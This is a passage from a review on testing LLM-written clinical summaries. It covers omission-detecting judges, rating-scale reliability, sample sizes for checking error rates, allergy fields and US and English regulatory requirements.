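The team then tested eight designs for an LLM judge, a second model that looks for errors in the first model's output. Depending on the design, the judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and it judged each note once or eight times. For each design, the team measured how often the judge scored the flawed note below its unflawed version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to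 0.63 on omissions.

Detecting omissions is even harder in a hospital, which has no complete version of the same note for comparison. Among the designs that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. Two yes-or-no designs flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones, so many of their warnings would be false.

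The prompt for Composo's own judge included an instruction that omissions are not errors, and deleting it made no useful difference. Telling the judge to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, but the judge still flagged 12% of complete notes. A judge from Google's Gemini family had the same weakness, though one of its two designs detected about a fifth of the omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms. Better models may therefore narrow the gap. Doctors do not seem to have this weakness, since those who reviewed draft messages to patients missed omissions about as often as factual errors.

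### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues improved the detection of omissions by replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with many closed ones. In their first method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. A second step removes doubtful facts and grades the rest by severity. A third step checks whether each remaining fact is in the note, and the program flags the note if a critical fact is missing.

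The second method does all this in one long prompt, which an automatic prompt-rewriting procedure produced. The model lists the facts, checks them and scores the note out of 10, and the method flags any note that scores below 10. It worked only when the model could reason before answering, although reasoning made most models worse at the clinical tasks that Wu and colleagues tested.

| | Separate steps | One prompt |
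|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

Both methods are clear improvements, but they still miss most omissions. Suppose that 30 of 100 notes lack something important. The first method would flag about seven of them, along with two complete notes. Of the 91 notes without a flag, 23 would still have an omission. That is 25%, compared with 30% before the check and 22% with the second method. Flagged notes are worth following up, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a note is complete.

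The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. When an ordinary judge received the list but still gave one overall score, its ability to tell flawed notes from clean ones rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Giving a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts into a completeness score would lose most of this gain, because one missing fact among nearly 40 hardly changes the percentage. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. A hospital that monitors this score could easily overlook a missing penicillin allergy.

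The team also ran both methods on 261 notes from the audit of AI scribes, and the false alarm rate rose to 22% for the first method and 44% for the second. Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions that the strict audit had rejected. With a stricter threshold, the second method detected 32% of the notes with a verified omission, with a false alarm rate of 5%. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own summaries.

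Neither method reliably detected when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The first flagged none of 57 such notes and the second flagged four. This may do little harm in prose, where a reader can still find the fact, but it can be dangerous in a structured summary, because prescribing software reads the allergy field and will not find a penicillin reaction under "past problems". Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately. They have not tested this, but it would be easy to do with fixed fields.

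A check for missing facts also cannot replace a check for unsupported entries, such as VeriFact. The first method's completeness score was poor at recognising added or altered content (0.66), because an invented entry does not remove any real fact from the summary. A hospital that relies on separate checks like these needs both.

### Learning from past summaries what matters

Hospital records are much longer than a consultation. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) worked with admissions of around 580 sentences each. Because having a language model judge the importance of every sentence is slow and expensive, their system learns from doctors' past choices instead.

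The data were 2.9 million sentences from 5,000 admissions to the internal medicine wards of an American academic hospital. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the doctor-written hospital course and labelled 5.9% as directly included, 30.5% as indirectly related and the rest as unrelated. A much smaller model then learned to predict which sentences a doctor would use. To check a new summary, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the notes and uses a language model to check whether the summary covers each of the top 100. It then shows a clinician the sentences that are not covered.

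For the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries of 25 admissions. For each summary, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions from OmitEHR and ten from a version in which GPT-5-mini ranked the sentences. The clinicians did not know which system had flagged each omission.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini ranks the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Possible omissions reviewed | 250 | 250 |
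| At least one clinician agreed | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
| Both clinicians agreed | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |
| Summaries with an omission that both accepted | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

In Stanford's MedAgentBrief pilot, which used the same Gemini model, doctors reported omissions in only 25 of 100 drafts. The prompts and patients differed, but the contrast suggests that busy doctors report only a fraction of what is missing. OmitEHR is also fast and cheap enough to run on every summary. It took under 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, about a sixth of the comparison version's cost.

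The clinicians may have accepted too many of the possible omissions, because each came with a short explanation written by a language model. The test included no decoys to check how often they would accept an unimportant sentence. Several accepted sentences may also describe the same missing fact, so an average of 5.6 accepted sentences per summary could mean fewer than 5.6 separate omissions.

Lin and colleagues measured how many of the flagged sentences were real omissions, but not how many omissions the system missed, because that would have required clinicians to read the full records. The top 100 sentences contained about half of the sentences that GPT-5-mini had labelled as included or related. Less information may have been lost than this suggests, because hospital notes repeat the same information.

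OmitEHR learns from doctors' summaries, which also have omissions, so it will rank an item low if doctors regularly leave it out. It has learned only what belongs in a summary of a hospital stay. To use it for medication or allergy lists, developers would have to train it on past lists, which are often out of date.

*CARE* (2026), by Bedi, Lin and colleagues, takes a similar approach but has a language model score each sentence for importance and coverage. It sets the thresholds for flagging a sentence using examples with known answers, so that the average rate of a chosen kind of error stays below a limit. It covers both omissions and hallucinations, and flags single sentences instead of rejecting the whole summary. This guarantee is more useful to a hospital than an arbitrary threshold, but it holds only while new summaries resemble the examples. A new model or a different type of ward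 could invalidate it.

### Why false placeholders may be easier to catch

These methods all have to determine which facts matter and whether the summary omits any of them. It is simpler to check for a false placeholder, such as "Latest potassium: not specified" when the notes do give a result. Potassium is already in the schema as a fact that matters, so the check only has to determine whether the notes contain a potassium result.

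A second experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that such a marker helps. They put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed a line and repeated the test with three models.

| F1 | Gaps not marked | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 62% |

The markers restored only part of the lost performance, but the gain was large for such a small change. Fox and colleagues point out that markers can't help check an ordinary note, because nobody knows where the gap is. In a structured summary, however, a placeholder shows where a gap may be.

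A check based on this idea could work as follows for the invented note.

1. The software collects every placeholder in the summary. The flawed summary has one, for the latest potassium.
2. It searches the patient's whole record, including old clinic letters, for the field's name and its abbreviations, such as "K", and gives the passages it finds to a language model.
3. The model must copy out a passage that gives a value or records an absence, or answer that there is none.
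4. The software confirms that the copied passage really is in the notes.

The search for potassium would find three lines. Line 5 gives potassium as the reason for stopping lisinopril and line 8 records a plan to repeat the test, but line 4 gives a result of 5.9 mmol/L on 13 March, so the placeholder is false. If the summary had "not specified" for allergies, as it should have, the search would find nothing and the placeholder would be correct. If a nurse had written "no allergies", that placeholder would be false too. The model also needs rules for near misses, such as the good one in Murin's prompt that "no family history of cognitive impairment" describes the family and does not count as a "no" for the patient.

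It is an inference that this check would work well. Fu and colleagues, Fox and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues did not test it, and there may be no published test yet. AbsenceBench contains no medical text, and every marker in it stands for a real gap, whereas many placeholders in a patient summary are justified.

Results from form-filling suggest caution. Sommer and colleagues asked nearly the same question in their presence check, and their system found only about three-quarters of the recorded values with it. Labruna and colleagues found that a model invented the most values when they asked about one item at a time, as this check would. Requiring an exact quotation should prevent many of those inventions, but the model can still quote a real passage that is about something else.

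The check is also likely to suit short summaries better than long forms. Zabolotnii's system left about 129 of 134 fields per note as "unknown", and fewer than two of these were false placeholders. If the check wrongly found a value for 2% of the justified placeholders, it would raise two or three false alarms per note, more than the real errors it could catch. The same rate would cause few false alarms in a summary with five or ten fields.

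The check would still miss the omitted diabetes, because a shortened problem list has no placeholder to flag. Developers could make some of these omissions detectable by giving the most important conditions their own fields, such as "diabetes: recorded, recorded as absent or not mentioned". If the model then overlooked the diabetes, it would have to write "not mentioned", which the check could compare with the notes. Each extra field also gives the model another chance to invent a value, so extra fields are probably worth adding only for conditions that would change treatment.

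## Testing a summary tool before clinical use

Before doctors start using a summary tool, the hospital has to decide whether the tool's errors are rare and mild enough. Besides counting the errors, the hospital needs to know which fields they are in, how much harm they could do, and how far it can trust a count from the few hundred summaries its clinicians have time to check.

### Rating scales

In many studies, doctors rate summaries instead of counting the errors in them. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a scale for this, the PDSQI-9. The team came mainly from the University of Wisconsin and included staff of Epic, which sells summary tools. A doctor reads the notes and the summary, then rates nine qualities, most of them from 1 to 5. These are whether the summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible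 and succinct, and whether it cites its sources, draws the notes together and avoids stigmatising language.

To test the scale, the team had GPT-4o and two smaller models summarise three to five notes for each of 200 patients. They told the models to make mistakes so that the summaries would vary widely in quality. The two smaller models, which wrote half of the summaries, received only bad instructions. Seven doctors then completed 779 evaluations, and their scores clearly separated the best summaries from the worst.

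Even so, the median score for accuracy was 5 out of 5. Either the models largely didn't follow the instruction to invent information, or the doctors missed much of the invented information. The score can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't record individual errors.

Agreement between the doctors also looks better than it is. The team reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.867, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between summaries. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance much as kappa does, was only 0.575. Most of the gap arises because this ICC describes the average of several doctors' scores. If one doctor's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *k* doctors' scores has reliability

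*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The middle column below uses this formula to work back from five doctors to one.

| Quality | Average of five doctors (ICC) | One doctor (calculated) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Cites its sources | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Accurate | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Thorough | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Comprehensible | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

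A hospital that has one doctor rate each summary should expect ratings about as reliable as those in the middle column of the table. Doctors agreed most about citations, which anyone can see. They agreed much less about accuracy and thoroughness, which matter most for safety.

The gap between the ICC and kappa is even wider in Deschepper's study of Dutch discharge letters. The 31 clinicians answered the 33 questions about content and 61 about layout, such as whether a section was present, and gave each summary an overall rating from "very bad" to "very good". The ICC for all the content and layout questions was 0.945, but the median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36. The ICC for the overall rating was 0.776.

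Deschepper attributes much of the gap to the layout questions, where 88% of the answers were "yes". Lopsided answers lower kappa because they raise the agreement expected by chance. If two clinicians each answer "yes" to 95 of 100 questions and agree on 92, chance would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. The ICC stays high because it depends on how much the questions differ, and easy layout questions differ a great deal from hard ones about drugs.

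The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that 0.945 is the reliability of all 31 clinicians' answers averaged together. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.36 for one clinician, the same as the median kappa. For the overall rating it gives about 0.10, so one clinician's "good" would barely help predict a colleague's rating.

Some of the disagreement came from the prompt, which asked for "temporary medication". Clinicians interpreted this term differently, so they disagreed even about output that wasn't wrong. A hospital can avoid this by defining every field in writing before scoring starts.

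### What an average score hides

Nearly 70% of the overall ratings in Deschepper's study were "good" or "very good", although clinicians reported an error in about a third of their answers about medication. The odds of a higher overall rating roughly doubled with each increase of ten percentage points in the share of content answers that were correct. But with 33 answers, an error about the admission date lowers that share by three points, the same as an error about a blood thinner.

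Scores also tend to bunch near the top. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* used a related scale with ten qualities and a maximum score of 50. Five of the seven AI scribes had a median of at least 45.5. On this scale, a note with full marks for nine qualities and the lowest possible mark for accuracy would score 46.

A count of errors in each field is harder to produce than an average score but easier to act on. If a hospital finds that "no known allergies" lacks a source in 12 of 300 summaries, it can change the prompt or the schema and measure that field again. It couldn't tell what to change from an average score of 4.2. Scales are still useful for qualities that can't be counted, such as how well a summary is organised.

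### Testing whether a summary keeps what matters

Another approach is to use the summary for a task and see how much worse the result is than with the full notes. *DistillNote* (Boll, Boll and colleagues, 2025) did this with 64,734 admission notes from MIMIC-IV, the American research database that Murin also used. Models wrote three summaries of each note: one in a single step, one with four short parts under fixed headings, and one that condensed those four parts further. The researchers then trained three models to predict whether the patient had heart failure, using either the full note or one type of summary.

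| Input | Average words | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.938 | 0.849 |
| Single-step summary | 262 | 0.927 | 0.820 |
| Four parts under headings | 195 | 0.921 | 0.805 |
| Condensed version | 87 | 0.900 | 0.783 |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with heart failure a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. AUPRC combines precision and recall over all thresholds. It fell about twice as fast as AUROC, which makes it the more conservative measure when only 22% of patients have the disease.

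The summaries kept most of the information about heart failure. (According to the abstract, the shortest ones were about 20 times smaller than the notes, but by word count they were less than five times smaller. The figure of 20 may come from dividing the 79% reduction in length by the 4% loss in AUROC.) The test needs no clinicians once the correct diagnoses are available, so a team can run it on thousands of summaries.

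Predicting heart failure from a summary is a weak test of the summary's safety. Heart failure leaves many traces in a note, such as swollen legs, breathlessness and diuretics, and a model can predict it from any of them. A penicillin allergy usually appears only once and doesn't help predict heart failure. One of the prompts also instructed the model to mention allergies only "if clinically relevant" and current drugs only if they had recently changed. A summary could therefore omit the whole medication list with little effect on the score.

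Other measures ranked the summaries differently. A language model acting as judge rated the condensed version best for avoiding made-up facts, although that version lost the most diagnostic information. Two clinicians who compared pairs of summaries preferred the single-step version to the condensed one for relevance in nine of 12 comparisons, but this result could be due to chance. A hospital adapting this method would do better to choose tasks that each depend on a single field, such as having a pharmacist use only the summary to identify which antibiotics the patient must not have.

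### Notes that a model has already written

Tests on old records also miss any problems that AI-written notes cause. Liu and colleagues, who planted "possible" diagnoses in the notes for 300 hospital stays, also tested what happens when AI-written summaries accumulate in the record.

They had Qwen3.8 summarise the earlier notes at various points in each stay and inserted these summaries so that they made up 5% to 50% of the record. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of either text copied from earlier human notes or standard phrases with no information about the patient. Seven models then wrote the hospital course from each version.

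The results were worse with AI summaries than with copied text. When AI summaries accounted for a quarter of the record, the main model, a version of Gemma 4, wrote about four more claims per hospital course, and the share of claims that matched the doctor's version fell by 3.7 percentage points. When they accounted for half, a judge model rated accuracy about 0.4 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5. Similarity to the doctor's wording fell for all seven models.

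Liu and colleagues also had Qwen reword the copied human notes without changing their content. The rewording had almost no effect, so the problem was the content of the AI summaries rather than their machine wording.

The effect was modest, at about half the usual variation between two runs of the same model. It may also reflect a poorer choice of facts more than false statements. The researchers checked claims against the hospital course written by the doctor, so a true fact that the doctor had left out counted as unsupported, and the share of claims that contradicted the doctor's version barely changed. But the experiment covered only one round of AI text, and hospitals add more every day.

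The planted diagnoses are more worrying for anyone who relies on scores, because the main model repeated up to a quarter of them, yet its average accuracy rating fell by only about 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues made 70 such comparisons across all the models and measures and found a clear difference in two, fewer than expected by chance. A hospital that tracked only an average quality score would not have noticed the extra diagnoses.

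### How many summaries to check

Suppose a hospital checks 100 summaries and finds no serious error. The true rate is probably not zero. If a share *p* of all summaries has a serious error, the chance of finding none in *n* independent summaries is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each summary independently has a probability *p* of containing an error, the chance of finding no errors in *n* summaries is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with finding none is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a test of 100 summaries finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%.

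The table applies the rule to a hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a month. The last column assumes that checking each summary takes 11 minutes, about the median for the junior doctors in the PDSQI-9 study. Patients in that study had only three to five notes each, so checking a summary of a long hospital record would take much longer.

| Summaries checked, no serious error found | Upper limit | Serious errors a month, at most | Hours of review |
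|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 18 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 55 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 550 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 5,500 |

A tool could therefore make no serious errors in a test of 100 summaries and still make ten a day in use. The test is still worth doing, because a result with no errors rules out a tool that fails for one patient in 20. But no hospital could check enough summaries by hand to show that serious errors happen less than once a month.

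If the reviewers find one serious error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if they find two, to about 6.3/*n*. With 100 summaries, these limits are about 4.7% and 6.3%.

The rule holds only if the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. In the trials, doctors who edited AI drafts often caught fewer than half of the plausible errors. A hospital can estimate the share its reviewers catch by adding a few summaries with known errors, without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

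The summaries also have to be independent and typical. Ten summaries of one patient's stay draw on the same notes and probably contain the same mistakes, so they provide little more evidence than one. Similarly, running the tool three times on each of 100 patients' notes does not produce a sample of 300 independent summaries. If all the patients come from one ward, the result applies only to that ward.

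### Allergies and other rare entries

A random sample contains few patients for whom a rare entry matters. Suppose that 10% of patients have a drug allergy in their notes. A random sample of 100 summaries would then include about ten patients with an allergy. Even if the tool reported all ten correctly, it could still be missing up to 26% of allergies (the upper 95% confidence limit). A hospital that used it for 1,000 patients with allergies a month could be losing up to 260 of these entries each month without knowing it.

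A better design is to draw a separate sample for each situation, say 300 patients with an allergy, 300 who deny having one and 300 with no mention of allergies in their notes. The table shows what the results might look like, using invented numbers.

| What the notes contain | Patients a month | Errors in 300 summaries | Expected errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug allergy | 1,000 | 6 with "not specified" | 20 |
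| A denial | 6,000 | 15 with "not specified" | 300 |
| Nothing about allergies | 3,000 | 12 with "no known allergies" | 120 |

The allergy field would be right for 95.6% of patients. The most common error is the mildest, since the doctor can ask again, so the decision depends on the other two errors. Each month, about 20 patients would have an allergy that the summary fails to mention, and about 120 would have a reassuring statement that nobody made. Given the size of the samples, the true figures could be as high as about 39 and 194.

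With these results, the hospital should probably not switch on the allergy field. It could require the tool to quote the notes before writing "no known allergies", then test again on new patients. Or it could leave allergies out of the AI summary and show the coded allergy list instead, if staff keep that list up to date.

The sample of 300 patients with an allergy should include some whom staff find by searching the notes for phrases such as "reaction to" or "rash after". The coded list is the easiest place to look, but it leaves out allergies recorded only in the text of an old letter, which the tool is also most likely to miss. The same approach works for other rare but important entries, such as blood thinners, implanted devices and drugs stopped in the past week.

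### A test plan

The plan below combines these points with the findings on prompts, forms, reviews and hospital tools. The second column shows which parts researchers have tested and which are matters of judgement.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Define each field in writing, then have two clinicians record the right values before they see the summary | Partly tested: unclear wording lowered agreement in Deschepper's study. Hiding the summary is judgement. |
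| Compare the summary with the whole record, not only with the notes the model received | Judgement, based on how little of the record some tools use |
| Score filled and empty fields separately | Tested: a blank form got 96% of fields right in Turin |
| Check every placeholder against the notes | Judgement |
| Grade the severity of each error | Tested, but doctors disagreed about individual cases |
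| Run the tool more than once on the same records | Tested: most pairs of summaries at Mount Sinai differed in content. The number of runs is judgement. |
| Include records with AI-written notes | Tested by Liu and colleagues, with notes they inserted themselves |
| Add summaries with known errors to measure the reviewers | Tested with draft replies to patients. Its use for summaries is judgement. |
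| Repeat the test after any change of model, prompt or schema | Tested for models and prompts by Murin. Extending it to the schema is judgement. |

Checking every placeholder is the step hospitals are most likely to skip, but it is fairly quick for a short summary. If a summary has ten fields and three placeholders, the reviewer has only three things to search for.

A first round of about 30 summaries is enough to find common faults, since it has a 96% chance of including at least one example of any fault that affects one summary in ten. The developers can then correct the prompt and the schema before the final test. The final test needs patients who were not in the first round, because otherwise it would measure how well the developers fixed cases they had already seen.

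The hospital should also set its limits before it sees the results, as Duke did in its trial of Scout. A sensible starting point is to have the same reviewers check the doctors' own summaries for the same patients. If doctors currently miss 3% of allergies, a tool that misses 2% is an improvement, though perhaps not if it also adds false denials. Setting the limit for each field requires clinical judgement and can't be reduced to a formula.

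Retesting is the hardest step to keep up. If serious errors doubled from 1% to 2% of summaries after a supplier changed the model, a monthly check of 100 summaries would find about two errors instead of one, and nobody would notice. A hospital therefore needs its supplier to announce such changes in advance. It should also keep a set of test records with known answers and run the old and new versions on the same records. It needs to replace some of those records from time to time, or developers will gradually adjust the tool to fit them.

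### What regulators and accreditors require

In the United States, a summary tool can probably reach a hospital without any review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January that is not legally binding, explains which software the law excludes from the definition of a device. The software must meet four conditions:

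1. It does not process medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for those recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

The consultancy Hardian Health, in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, quotes a passage that treats "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)" as outside the definition of a device. Software that copies a potassium level into a summary, or writes "not specified" instead, may therefore not be a device, although software that calculates the level from a laboratory analyser's signal is one.

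According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, this exemption does not cover software that supports time-critical decisions, and FDA warns that clinicians may rely on such software too much when they are in a hurry. Summaries sold for emergency treatment may therefore be regulated differently from those sold for routine discharge. The fourth condition is also easier to meet for values than for placeholders, because a doctor can open the note that "5.9 mmol/L" came from, but "not specified" has no source note to open.

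The rules could change. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments, until 19 October, on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The law firm Covington (2026) describes the proposed approach as weighing what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, against the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A summary ranks low on the first criterion because it only gives information, but one that omits an allergy ranks higher on the second. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the American market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

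Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors are lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is reasonable for faults that affect every customer, such as a model that adds up doses wrongly. A supplier with hundreds of customers could check 3,000 summaries, which is too many for a small hospital. But the supplier can't easily find out that one hospital's old letters never reach the model, or that its doctors use an abbreviation in an unusual way, so somebody has to test the tool on local records, whoever pays for it.

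The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) lists its five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validating safety, and transparency and training. Certification is voluntary, and Garewal mentions no maximum error rate. A hospital could use a plan like the one above as evidence that it validates safety, but it would still have to set its own error limits.

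England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Each requires a log of possible hazards, a written safety case and a clinician who oversees the work. A false placeholder in the allergy field would belong in that log, and the entry would need an estimate from testing of how often the error happens and how much harm it could do.

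In an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 doctors in early 2026, which Garewal cites, 88% said robust safety validation was important for wider use of AI. Researchers have done little of this validation so far. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of clinical summaries published between June 2024 and September 2025. Half of them analysed errors such as omissions and hallucinations, but only one assessed the risk to patients by combining how likely an error was with how much harm it could do.
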